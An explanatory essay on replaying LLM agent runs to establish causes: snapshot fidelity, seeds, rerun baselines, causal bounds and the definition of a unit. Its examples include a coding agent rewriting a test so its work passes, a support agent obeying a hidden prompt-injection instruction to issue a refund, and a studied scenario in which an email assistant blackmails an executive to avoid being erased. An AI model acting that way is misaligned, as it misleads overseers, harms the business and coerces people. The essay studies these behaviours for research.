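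Playback restores what the agent has read, but not the changes it made to its environment. If the log contains "file created" and playback does not rerun the command, the file will not exist when the agent continues live. Luan and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to cases where something else resets, isolates or restores the outside state. In an altered replay, playback mainly rebuilds the conversation, and a snapshot or re-execution has to rebuild the environment.

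### Identical snapshots that did not reproduce the run

A common way to check a snapshot is to compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and two different sets of data almost never share one. In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp published an experiment in which this check passed but the replay was still wrong.

The tests used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment that can make tool calls fail at random. With the random failures turned off, the hash check passed for all 108 states in the main test. It also detected all 45 deliberate changes to single fields of a snapshot, but it could not detect anything that the snapshot left out.

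They then turned the failures on at rates of 5% and 20% and took snapshots of 24 states. A fixed script of correct moves, rather than a model, continued each run, repeating a failed call up to ten times. The table shows how many of the 24 states had two continuations that differed when each state had its own seed.

| Comparison | 5% failures | 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
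| Live run and state rebuilt by re-executing the prefix | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and snapshot restored into a process with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies, compared with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and snapshot restored with the random stream's position | 0 | 0 |

The restored state lacked the position in the random number stream. If the original run had used 40 random numbers before the snapshot, the live run would continue with number 41, but a restored process with the same seed would start again near the beginning of the sequence. The tools therefore failed at different calls. Re-executing the prefix avoided the fault because it used the same random numbers before reaching the snapshot point.

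The shared seed did little to keep the states the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that unrelated random numbers would have made about 45% of the states differ at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher one. With the shared seed, 38% and 83% differed.

Comparing the restored copies, or clones, with one another did not reveal the fault because all five started at the same wrong position. In an earlier version of the experiment without seeds, the clones disagreed in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, so the comparison would have revealed the fault. Setting a seed, normally good practice, made the clones agree and hid it. Only a comparison with a run that did not start from the snapshot could reveal it.

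The fault didn't show in the final scores either. They were the same in all 24 states under every condition, because the script repeated failed calls until they succeeded. A researcher who checked only whether the task succeeded would have concluded that the replay was perfect.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran the experiment without a model, so they did not measure how much such a fault would change an agent's behaviour. A script can only respond to an error message by trying again, but a language model may also choose another tool or give up, so some runs would probably end differently.

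### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by replaying it should publish a replay certificate. The certificate gives the measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run, all with unedited histories.

- The reference must be a separate execution, either the live run or a state rebuilt from the recorded prefix. Agreement among clones is not sufficient.
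- The measure must fit the claim. Bit-for-bit agreement is necessary only for claims about one particular run. A claim about how often something happens needs repeated continuations whose results match those of live runs within a stated margin.
- Researchers must set the required rate or margin in advance.
- They must also show that the check can detect faults, for instance by introducing some deliberately.
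- The measurement must use the same environment and model provider as the study itself. On a server that Pakhomov and Nijkamp controlled, all 34 repeated model calls gave identical results. On a hosted service, none of four did.

This is more demanding than current practice. Shah, by their account, mentions such a measurement but gives no figure. Gonuguntla's comparison of return codes comes closer because it measures agreement with the original run, but certifying a single run would also require comparing full outputs.

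Like any unedited replay, a certificate covers only what the test continuation uses. With only 24 states, finding no differences would be compatible with a true difference rate of up to 14%, even if the states had been sampled at random.

### Different checks, different answers

The number of replays that count as faithful depends heavily on what one compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed AppWorld runs by an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, without calling the model. They replayed each run twice under each of two rules, for a total of 284 replays. One rule seeded the random generator once, at the start, while the other reset it to the same seed before every interaction. The table shows how many of the 71 runs matched the original in both attempts.

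| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed reset before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed outputs, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from login tokens, whose expiry times depend on the random generator. The printed expiry time differed in 25 runs. When Liu and Lu executed the rest of the code anyway, 24 of these runs reached the original database and verdict, and one did not finish in time. In four other runs the database differed, but the verdict was the same.

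The printed differences did not affect the recorded code, but a live agent would have read the new text and might have acted differently.

Liu and Lu also found that two reconstructions can pass every check and still behave differently later. In one run, both rules reproduced the outputs, the database changes and the verdict, and the final database contents were identical. Liu and Lu then added one command requesting a password reset. Both reconstructions gave the same response but stored different data, including different reset codes. Setting both generators to the same position removed the difference.

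A second test on the same run showed a more serious difference. Under one rule, every login produced the same token, while under the other, the run used 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu logged out with the latest token and then tried to change a playlist with the first one. This worked when the tokens were different. When they were the same, the logout had cancelled the token, so the app refused the change. An altered agent that took these steps would have been blocked in only one of the reconstructions.

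Checking the restoration can itself introduce errors. After AppWorld's grader runs, the database export function points to a different copy of the database. If Liu and Lu had exported the data after grading, ten of the 68 matching runs would have looked like mismatches.

Liu and Lu studied one old version of AppWorld and chose the run with the hidden differences to explain a mechanism, so their study does not show how common such differences are. They found none in 12 cases from another benchmark.

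### A world inside one program

Complete restoration is easiest when a single program contains the whole environment. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduces Interphyre, a simulator of two-dimensional physics puzzles with 25 levels and 250,000 puzzles checked to be solvable. The same seed, settings and actions produce bit-for-bit identical motion. A researcher can save the state at a particular event, such as two objects touching, and start several branches from it.

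The simulator's snapshot saves how long each contact has lasted, along with positions and speeds, because many puzzles count as solved only after two objects have touched for a certain time. Without the contact durations, two branches could look identical on screen and still reach different results.

In one level, a falling red ball triggers a catapult that throws a green ball towards a basket. Chandra and colleagues took two versions of the level, each with a known solution, and saved the state when the red ball hit the catapult. For each branch, they restored this state and ran the simulation for 30 more steps, by which time the green ball was in the air. They then continued the simulation unchanged, with a nearby black ball removed, or with the red ball made smaller.

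| Version | No change | Black ball removed | Red ball made smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 8 | success | failure | success |
| Seed 5 | success | success | failure |

In seed 8, the green ball bounces off the black one into the basket. In seed 5, it flies straight in. Averaged over the two versions, each change causes failure half the time, and only the individual branches show which object mattered in which version. Exact replay should reveal this kind of unit-level effect for agents. In this example, one program controls the restoration.

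### Websites and other people

Many agents work in environments that researchers cannot restore. A live website changes its content, responds to other visitors, and may keep a record of what the agent did the first time. If the agent sent an email, the recipient has already read it. Recorded pages and replies are useful only while the altered agent sends the same requests and messages as the original.

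Researchers can replace these parts with simulations, such as a local copy of the website or a language model that plays the other person. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) simulates the user in conversations. It saves the complete state just before the simulated user replies, then restores it and inserts a different reply. The agent's earlier actions and their effects stay the same in every branch.

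Simulating an environment makes it restorable but also less like the real one. A copied website may lack the original's recent content and security checks, and agents can behave quite differently on different versions of a site. A simulated colleague may be more patient or predictable than a real one. An agent that notices it is in a simulation may change its behaviour.

If the original run already used a simulated colleague, a replay can be exact, but the run itself was artificial from the beginning. If the original colleague was a person and only the replay uses a simulation, the altered run differs from the original in both the missing sentence about review and the colleague. The researcher can separate these two changes by also running the unedited version with the simulated colleague. That comparison is fair, but both of its runs replace the person the agent originally dealt with.

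## What repeated runs show when the replay is not exact

With a hosted model or a live website, an unedited replay often doesn't reproduce the original run. A single altered replay then doesn't give Y_c(u), because the outcome might have changed even without the alteration. Repeated runs can still show how often an alteration changes the outcome, and sometimes they also provide a good deal of information about the single run.

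### The unedited rerun as a baseline

Suppose the coding agent rewrote the test. A researcher deletes the sentence about review and reruns the agent once, and this time it repairs the code. If the agent also repairs the code in 40% of reruns with the sentence still there, this result would occur 40% of the time even if the deletion had no effect. The researcher therefore needs to measure how often reruns differ from the original run, both with the deletion and without it. Only the amount by which the rate with the deletion exceeds the rate without it is evidence of an effect, just as a drug trial counts only the recoveries beyond those in the placebo group.

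Even a small baseline rate of changed verdicts can matter. According to *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), rerunning four agents on a batching server changed 1.4% to 6.3% of the verdicts with the same seed and 6.7% to 15.1% with a new seed. At the same-seed rates, someone who made an irrelevant change to 400 runs would find about 6 to 25 changed verdicts, and could present any of them as an effect of that change.

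*CausalOdyssey* (2026) uses several language-model agents to rank possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. It removes agents one at a time to measure their contributions, but the removed agents all run after the ranking is finished and cannot affect it. The share of the 624 patients with the correct diagnosis in first place still changed by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, because each rerun sampled a new ranking.

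In other settings the baseline is large. *ReplayRCA*, the benchmark described earlier in which a second model proposes one corrected action for a failed run, subtracts this baseline, the success rate of continuations from the agent's original action. When the experimenters picked a step at random and replayed the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, although every recorded run had failed. A diagnosis with no content scored −0.6, but would have scored almost 28 points without the subtraction.

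The baseline also depends on where the rerun starts. In one failed run from the benchmark, continuations from the original action succeeded in 0 of 5 attempts at step 34, 3 of 5 at step 42 and 1 of 5 at step 43. One model proposed a different refund at step 42, and none of the five continuations from it succeeded. Compared with the baseline of 3 in 5, this correction looks harmful rather than merely useless. But with only five continuations per action, the difference could be chance. If the two actions were equally good, three successes among ten attempts would all come from the same action about one time in six.

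Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, made the same comparison for systems of cooperating agents. They restored failed runs at a step that contained a local error, then continued with the error either left in or corrected by another model. The table shows the continuations' success rates for four of their seven settings.

| System and tasks | Error left in | Error corrected |
|---|---|---|
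| MathChat, general-knowledge questions | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| MetaGPT, general-knowledge questions | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, research tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% |

The corrected runs succeeded at similar rates in the first three rows, but only the first two rows show a clear effect from the correction. In the third, most of the failed runs that succeeded after correction would have succeeded on a rerun without it, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Successful runs can also fail on a rerun. Only 36.7% of Magentic-One's successful runs succeeded again when Huang and colleagues replayed them without correcting anything.

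Some of this variation is avoidable. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robot-control model was run three times from each simulator seed in a deterministic simulator, and the runs disagreed on 39% to 60% of seeds. Once the experimenters also seeded the model's own sampling noise, three repeats agreed on all 100 seeds tested. The paper also gives a reason to collect both kinds of rerun together, since a baseline from an earlier round could mislead. Over eleven rounds with identical code, the model's basic success rate ranged over 14.5 points, more than chance sampling would explain.

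More reruns shrink random error but not error from a faulty restoration. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses reruns to train programming agents, warns that averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that starting the edited and unedited reruns from the same restored state makes the comparison fair, but they found using seeded copies that the restored state may still be wrong.

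### What two averages say about individual runs

With enough reruns, the researcher knows p1, the share of runs in which the agent rewrites the test when the sentence about review is present, and p0, the share when it is absent. These two rates give only a range for the share of runs in which the sentence causes a rewrite that would not otherwise have happened, as in the earlier example with rates of 30% and 10%.

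To find the limits, let a be the share of runs in which the agent would rewrite the test either way. The sentence then switches a share

b = p1 − a

from no to yes. Since a counts runs with a rewrite under both conditions, it cannot exceed p1 or p0. It also cannot be less than p1 + p0 − 1, because two groups that together exceed 100% must overlap. Putting the largest and smallest values of a into the formula gives

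max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ b ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

With p0 = 0.2 and p1 = 0.5, b lies between 30% and 50%. Each column below fits the two rates perfectly.

| Type of run | Most overlap | Independent outcomes | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite either way | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Rewrite only with the sentence | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Rewrite only without it | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| No rewrite either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |

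Statisticians call these limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that randomisation cannot tighten them. The interval's width is the smallest of p0, 1 − p0, p1 and 1 − p1, so it shrinks to zero as either rate approaches 0 or 1.

We can narrow the range by assuming that the sentence never prevents a rewrite. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that a no-prevention assumption like this gives a single answer, which here would be exactly 30%. The assumption can be reasonable for a vaccine, but it is hard to defend for an agent, because a single changed token can redirect a whole run.

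Dividing the runs into groups is safer. *What's the Harm?* (2022) proves that applying the formula within each group and averaging the results gives the best possible limits. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p0 = 0 and p1 = 0.2, and half are hard, with p0 = 0.4 and p1 = 0.8. The overall rates are still 0.2 and 0.5, but the easy tasks give exactly 20% and the hard ones give 40% to 60%, so the average lies between 30% and 40%. The gain in real data can be modest. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which grouping lowered the upper limit from 23.7% to 16.8% and left the lower limit at zero.

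*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) narrows the limits by adding observational data to experimental data. The observational data help when units choose their own treatment and that choice is related to how they would respond, but they add little when the researcher writes the instructions.

An agent's runs can be grouped much more finely than a hospital's patients. Reruns from a saved state all share exactly the same history, and late in a run the outcome may be nearly certain under each condition. Exact replay is the limiting case, in which the reruns also share their random numbers, so each rate is 0 or 1 and the interval has no width.

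A nearly exact replay is also useful. Suppose a researcher records runs without the sentence, then adds it and reruns them with the same random numbers. In 35% of the pairs, the agent rewrites the test only when the sentence is present. If 5% of the altered reruns end differently than they would have in an exact replay, at most 5% of the pairs are in the wrong category, so the true share is between 30% and 40%. The researcher would have to estimate that 5% from reruns without the sentence, assuming that altered reruns are equally repeatable. Repeating each altered rerun would partly test this assumption.

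### Redrawing one step at a time

Jaineet Shah's Causal Agent Replay, published in June 2026, is a system for finding the step that caused a failure. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund is the harmful action, but the agent decided on it one step earlier.

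The system can intervene on a step in five ways.

- Redraw the agent's action from the same model and the same text.
- Force a particular action.
- Replace the result that a tool returned.
- Edit the history the agent sees.
- Replace the model from that step onward.

Redrawing a step changes only the sampling noise, so it is equivalent to rerunning the agent from that step without edits. Shah uses it to find the step responsible for the failure. The system keeps the recorded actions before step k, redraws step k, lets the agent continue many times, and compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded failure.

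The difficulty is that a repeated run also redraws every later step. Suppose the support agent decides to give a refund in 60% of draws, and neither the lookup nor the step that issues the refund can change the outcome.

| Redraw from | Bad outcomes | Drop from the recorded failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 60% | 40 points |
| Decision | 60% | 40 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | 0 points |

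The lookup seems as important as the decision only because redrawing the lookup also lets the agent decide again. Shah's point-of-commitment rule addresses this by selecting the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing steps after that one no longer rescues the run. In this example, the rule correctly selects the decision.

However, the rule's answer can depend on the number of reruns. If the agent backed out at the refund step in 2% of draws, a large enough sample would detect this and the rule would pick the refund, but a small sample would probably miss it and the rule would pick the decision instead. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the table avoids this dependence. Moving the start of the redraw from the lookup to the decision changes nothing, while moving it past the decision raises the rate of bad outcomes by 40 points. *SIRCA* (2026) raises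 the broader problem that effects on the final outcome often fail to distinguish the step where an error began from later steps that pass it on.

Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. Correcting either one rescues the run, so each seems fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The system goes through the recorded steps in a random order, holding one more fixed each time. It resamples the remaining steps and measures how much each newly fixed step raises the chance of failure. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders.

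Shah tested this on a synthetic model that fails only if two steps both go wrong. His formula for the total effect implies that each step goes wrong in 30% of redraws. With both steps redrawn, the failure rate is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Holding one step at its bad outcome raises the rate to 0.30, and holding both raises it to 1. A step therefore contributes 0.21 if it is held first and 0.70 if it is held second, averaging 0.455. The system estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one. In a second synthetic model, with one decisive step in the middle, the point-of-commitment rule identified that step.

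These tests show that the estimators work when the true answer is known and the steps are simple random events. They provide little evidence about real agents, for which Shah gives a demonstration but no measured accuracy. He notes that random numbers are difficult to reuse once the texts diverge, that a judge model that scores outcomes adds its own errors, and that the system does not handle real tools with lasting effects. Exact Shapley values require too much computation as the number of steps grows, so the system estimates them from a sample of step orderings.

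The redrawn steps use fresh random numbers, so the results describe all the runs that could follow from the recorded history, not the recorded run itself.

### Edits that turn a failure into a success

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) uses a language model to propose three small corrections to each step of a failed run. A step scores 1 for causal responsibility if at least one correction leads to success, and 0 otherwise. The system then keeps the successful correction that changes the fewest tokens. Across four benchmarks, it found a successful correction for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The rate ranged from 21.9% on difficult questions that required web searches to 52.4% on school mathematics.

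The score has no baseline. If an unedited rerun succeeds with probability r, at least one of three succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − r)³.

If r is 27.7%, as *ReplayRCA* measured, at least one of three tries succeeds 62% of the time. Even if r is 1%, a run with ten steps gets thirty tries, and at least one succeeds about a quarter of the time. These figures don't carry over directly to CausalFlow, because Bonagiri and colleagues executed the altered runs only on the programming benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, a language model predicted or judged the result. Bonagiri and colleagues checked a sample of repairs on the two web benchmarks by hand and confirmed 91% and 86% of those they could decide.

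A correction may also succeed without addressing the original mistake. The prompt for generating corrections included the right answer and an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the success rate of individual corrections fell by 21 points on the difficult web questions and by 6 on medical ones, but rose by 6 on programming tasks.

On programming tasks, a method that criticised and rewrote the whole solution repaired 80.3% of failures, while CausalFlow repaired 41.2%. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) found a similar pattern. Rewriting the lines that tests pointed to succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, and rewriting equally long passages elsewhere, as a placebo, succeeded in 1.1%. Starting again without any guidance did better than either.

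CausalFlow thus shows that a failure can be repaired at some step, which helps with debugging and producing training examples. It doesn't show what this run would have done, or how often runs like it would improve. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a matched design to answer the second question for a single decision. It holds the earlier steps fixed and draws several next actions from the original text and the same number from an edited version. Stopping after the next action keeps later random differences out of the comparison, but it also means the design doesn't show whether a better next action leads to a better result.

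### Resampling a chain of reasoning

The same approach works inside a single answer. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before answering. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured which sentences in that chain affect the result. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains had 144 sentences on average. The method has three steps for each sentence.

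1. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, and let the model finish 100 times.
2. Cut the text just before the sentence and let the model finish 100 times, so that it writes a new sentence there.
3. Discard the completions from step 2 whose new sentence means much the same as the old one, and compare the final answers.

The third step is necessary because the model often writes the same thought again, which says nothing about what happens without it. With p(A) for the probability of answer A when the sentence is present and p′(A) for its probability when a different sentence takes its place, the importance of the sentence is

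Σ p′(A) log(p′(A) / p(A)),

where the sum runs over all answers. The value is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If there are two possible answers and the sentence raises the chance of the correct one from 40% to 80%, it is 0.38.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than those that carried out calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, had ranked calculations highest. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20, which is wrong, until its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first. The chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point misses the sentence's effect, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

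The content of a deleted sentence can still reappear several sentences later. In the successor study, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until that content was absent from the whole chain. In their scenario, an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to erase it and that he is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times per sentence.

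Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them hardly affected the decision. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points in an evenly balanced choice between two options. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding about what the models wrote, and they don't rule out that self-preservation plays a role inside the network without appearing in the text.

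They also found that the effect of an inserted sentence depends on whether the model wrote it. Sentences the experimenters wrote to express doubt or raise ethical concerns had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A sentence the model didn't write often reads oddly in context, and the model may ignore it. The same could happen even in an exact replay if the researcher writes new text into the agent's notes.

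Sometimes no single step is responsible for the result. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the chain, usually with no sudden jump. An investigator who changed one sentence at a time could therefore find almost no effect, even though the hint had changed the result.

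All of these results are about distributions. Bogdan and colleagues measure how a sentence affects the many ways a chain could continue, not whether the recorded chain would have ended differently without it. Macar and colleagues argue that the distribution is the right thing to study to understand a reasoning model, since any single chain is one sample from it. Sampling the continuations takes a lot of computing time. At 100 completions for each of 144 sentences, a single chain of average length requires roughly 30 million tokens.

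### When runs like this one are enough

Many decisions don't require the unit-level answer. A developer deciding whether to delete the sentence about review from every future prompt needs only the two rates, just as Holland's education director does. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) shows that averaging over faithful replays from saved states gives the correct average difference for a chosen action and history.

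Suppose a company wants to know whether the sentence caused the rewrite that damaged a customer's code. If the agent rewrites the test in half of reruns with the sentence and a fifth without it, then the sentence was necessary in at least 60%, and possibly all, of the runs that had both the sentence and a rewrite. That may justify removing the sentence, but it doesn't establish whether the sentence caused the rewrite in the run that damaged the customer's code.

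The researcher can get a much firmer answer by restoring a state shortly before the action. Suppose the agent then rewrites the test in 98% of unedited reruns and 3% of reruns without the sentence. In at least (0.98 − 0.03) / 0.98, or 97%, of the unedited runs where the agent rewrote the test, it would not have done so without the sentence. The recorded run is one of these, so the sentence was very probably necessary from that point on, even though no rerun was exact.

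## Whether the rerun agent is the same unit

Even a perfect replay involves two executions of a program, and the second comes after the first. Imbens and Rubin, who tie a unit to a point in time, call it "a fundamental mistake" in *Causality* to treat one object at two times as one unit. If the coding agent rewrote the test on Monday and a researcher replays the run on Tuesday, their definition gives two units, u1 and u2. The researcher has observed Y_t(u1) and Y_c(u2), but Y_c(u1) is still missing. The difference between the two observed values is the effect of the sentence about review on Monday's agent only if

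Y_c(u2) = Y_c(u1),

and nobody has observed the right-hand side.

### Monday's agent and Tuesday's agent

Imbens and Rubin explain why time matters with the example of someone who takes aspirin for headaches on different occasions. The person's sensitivity to the drug may have changed, evenings may differ from mornings, and one headache may be worse than another. None of these differences applies to an agent whose state a researcher has fully restored. But Imbens and Rubin also apply their definition to a tap. For them, our confidence that turning the tap will produce water, as it did yesterday, rests on an assumption that two units are alike, and they remain two units even under that assumption.

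The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) sees less of a contrast here. In the comments under his blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*, he agrees that carrying a result from one time to another requires assumptions, but points out that carrying it from one person to another does too. He is more bothered that statisticians estimate an average and then treat it as each individual's effect, often without saying so. A reader of the blog adds that a golf coach who wants to advise one golfer should watch that golfer play a hole 100 times rather than 100 golfers play it once. So even if Monday's and Tuesday's agents are two units, they are far more alike than any two patients.

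For a program, "point in time" could also mean either the calendar date or the position in the run, such as the moment just before the agent touched the test. The position in the run seems more natural, since a program has no access to the date unless it reads a clock. Imbens and Rubin themselves illustrate potential outcomes with the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows George Bailey the world as it would have been without him. George sees this second world after the first, but Imbens and Rubin still count it as the missing potential outcome. Presumably the order doesn't matter because the angel has changed history instead of waiting for another occasion. Restoring a program to an earlier state comes closer to changing history than anything in medicine does.

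### What a reset can check

Holland describes how scientists manage without a large population of units, which he calls the scientific solution. Testing one unit twice requires the two assumptions behind his light-switch example, which he calls temporal stability (the response does not depend on when the test takes place) and causal transience (the first test does not affect the second). Comparing two units instead requires unit homogeneity, meaning that both units would respond alike to t and alike to c. Scientists prepare samples to look identical in all relevant respects, which makes homogeneity plausible without proving it. Holland considers all these assumptions untestable because even the most careful scientist can never be absolutely certain of them.

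A reset puts the researcher in a stronger position than the person at the light switch, who has to hope that the first flick left no lasting effect on the lamp. The researcher can erase the traces of the first run and compare two saved states bit by bit, not just by the properties that someone thought to measure. After the original run under t, the researcher can also restore the state four times and run the conditions in the order t, c, t, c.

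- If the first replay under t matches the original, neither the delay nor the original run has changed anything that this continuation uses.
- If the second replay under t also matches, the altered run in between left nothing behind that affects t.
- If the two altered runs match each other, the altered outcome is repeatable.

None of these comparisons includes the altered outcome on Monday. The altered agent might read a file that the original agent never opened and that changed overnight. Both altered runs would then agree with each other but be wrong about Monday. The researcher has to rule this out by showing that the saved state included everything the altered agent used.

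A verified reset lets a researcher check most of what Holland had to assume. One assumption is left, that the same program with the same state and inputs would have given the same output on Monday. We assume the same about a calculator when it shows 56 for 7 × 8 today and we say it would have shown 56 yesterday. Nobody can test that directly, but we would need a specific reason to doubt it.

### Three candidates for the unit

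Whether a rerun involves the same unit also depends on what we include in u. There are at least three candidates.

| Unit | A rerun has the same unit if it has the same | Outcome under one condition |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | weights | a rate across all runs of the task |
| The run up to the change | weights, history and environment | a rate across continuations of this history |
| The run with its noise and numerical conditions | weights, history, environment, random numbers and arithmetic | one definite outcome |

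Choosing a row means choosing a definition of "the same unit", and the choice should depend on the question. Once the row is chosen, whether a particular rerun meets its requirement is a factual matter.

If the unit is the weights, every run of the model is another observation of the same unit. The agent rewrites the test in some runs and not in others, so Y_t(u) can't be a single outcome. Imbens and Rubin allow random potential outcomes, so Y_t(u) can be the rate of rewriting. With the earlier rates of 30% and 10%, the effect of the sentence on this unit is 20 percentage points. Ordinary experiments can measure this effect without a replay.

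If the unit is the run up to the point of the change, reruns from the restored state count as the same unit even when they use fresh random numbers. The outcome is still a rate, but it now applies to this particular history. In the example, the agent rewrote the test in 98% of reruns with the sentence and 3% without it.

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) uses roughly this kind of unit. It simulates 67 comparisons from past marketing experiments, each with 1,000 agents that represent real customers. The simulator keeps nothing from one query to the next, so every agent can receive both versions of the marketing. The paper calls the difference between an agent's two responses an individual treatment effect. If the model samples each response afresh, a single difference mixes the effect of the marketing with chance, and separating them requires repeated queries. The effect is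 also that of the marketing on the simulated agent, which may respond differently from the customer.

The third candidate corresponds to u in a structural causal model. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, admits that it sounds fatalistic to say a person's identity determines their response to a treatment. He thinks the claim sounds reasonable once u stands for all the conditions that might affect the response, including those that arise after the treatment.

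For an agent, the later conditions include random numbers that the run has not yet used. A pseudo-random generator's current state already determines these numbers, so they are part of the agent's state at the moment of the change. Numbers from a physical source of randomness don't exist yet at that moment, so a researcher can hold them fixed only by recording them once they are generated.

Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, also treat the seed as part of the unit, and count game-playing agents that learned by trial and error as different agents if their seeds differ. In a deterministic environment, each agent repeats its own fixed behaviour, so an experimenter can see what happens both with and without an intervention. They offer this as an answer to Holland's problem, but call it an assumption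 that might be too strong for humans or animals, and mention that GPUs can make reproducibility difficult. Their formal statement is about averages over a set of seeds, but the same reasoning applies to each matched pair of runs if both groups use the same seeds and are deterministic.

Only the third candidate gives a single value for Y_c(u), but it is the hardest to restore. Strictly, one different rounding error makes the rerun a different unit, even if it produces the same text. It seems sensible to ignore rounding differences that don't change any token.

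### Other users' requests as interference

To learn from several units, Imbens and Rubin add the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). It requires that one unit's outcome does not depend on other units' treatments, and that each treatment has only one version.

Batching can break the first requirement. Imbens and Rubin give the example of two people with headaches in the same room. If you don't take an aspirin, your complaining may keep my headache going even if I take one. I then have four potential outcomes instead of two, depending on which of us takes an aspirin. An agent on a busy server is in a similar position. Suppose b1 is the set of other requests on the server during the original run and b2 the set during the replay. The agent's four potential outcomes are

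Y(t, b1), Y(t, b2), Y(c, b1) and Y(c, b2).

These outcomes form six possible pairs. Two pairs differ only in the sentence, two only in the other requests, and two in both. A researcher who replays the run on a hosted service normally gets Y(t, b1) − Y(c, b2), where both differ.

Imbens and Rubin describe two remedies for interference that have counterparts here.

- Agricultural researchers leave unfertilised strips between plots so that fertiliser does not leak from one to the next. Batch-invariant kernels or an otherwise idle server do the same for an agent, provided the original run also had this protection.
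- If pupils in a class affect one another, the whole class can be the unit. Here the unit would be the server with all its requests, and the researcher would have to replay all of them. That works for an unedited replay. But if the altered agent writes a longer message, later batches change as well.

The epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman, whose talk Gelman's post discusses, argues that researchers can now model interference instead of assuming there is none. A model could estimate how much other requests change the agent's behaviour on average, but that average wouldn't show how they affected a particular run.

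The second requirement, a single version of each treatment, is easy to overlook in a replay. Imbens and Rubin give the example of two aspirin tablets, one fresh and one too old to be fully effective. The condition "without the sentence about review" also has several versions, because a researcher could delete the sentence, replace it with a neutral one of the same length, or write that somebody will review the change. The agent might repair the code under one version and rewrite the test under another, so Y_c(u) has no definite value until the researcher specifies the exact text. Alternatively, the researcher can define the treatment as a random choice among the versions, as Imbens and Rubin suggest for the tablets. They also suggest a coarser outcome, such as whether a patient is alive instead of a detailed measure of health. For the agent, the coarser outcome could be whether it rewrote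 the test instead of the exact text it produced, but that helps only if every version leads to the same decision.

### Weights, hardware or conversation

Philosophers have asked a related question about language models, usually to work out which entity, if any, has a mind or interests. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the main answers.

| View | What the individual is | A difficulty |
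|---|---|---|
| Model | the function that the weights define | it behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | a piece of hardware running the model | one conversation may move between data centres, and one GPU may serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | the model as it runs on one conversation, on any hardware | a conversation may switch to another model partway through |
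| Thread | a sequence of virtual instances that take over the same conversation | the individual may be spread over several models |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours threads. Jonathan Birch rejects all four views, arguing that only the transcript and similar weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for anything to persist.

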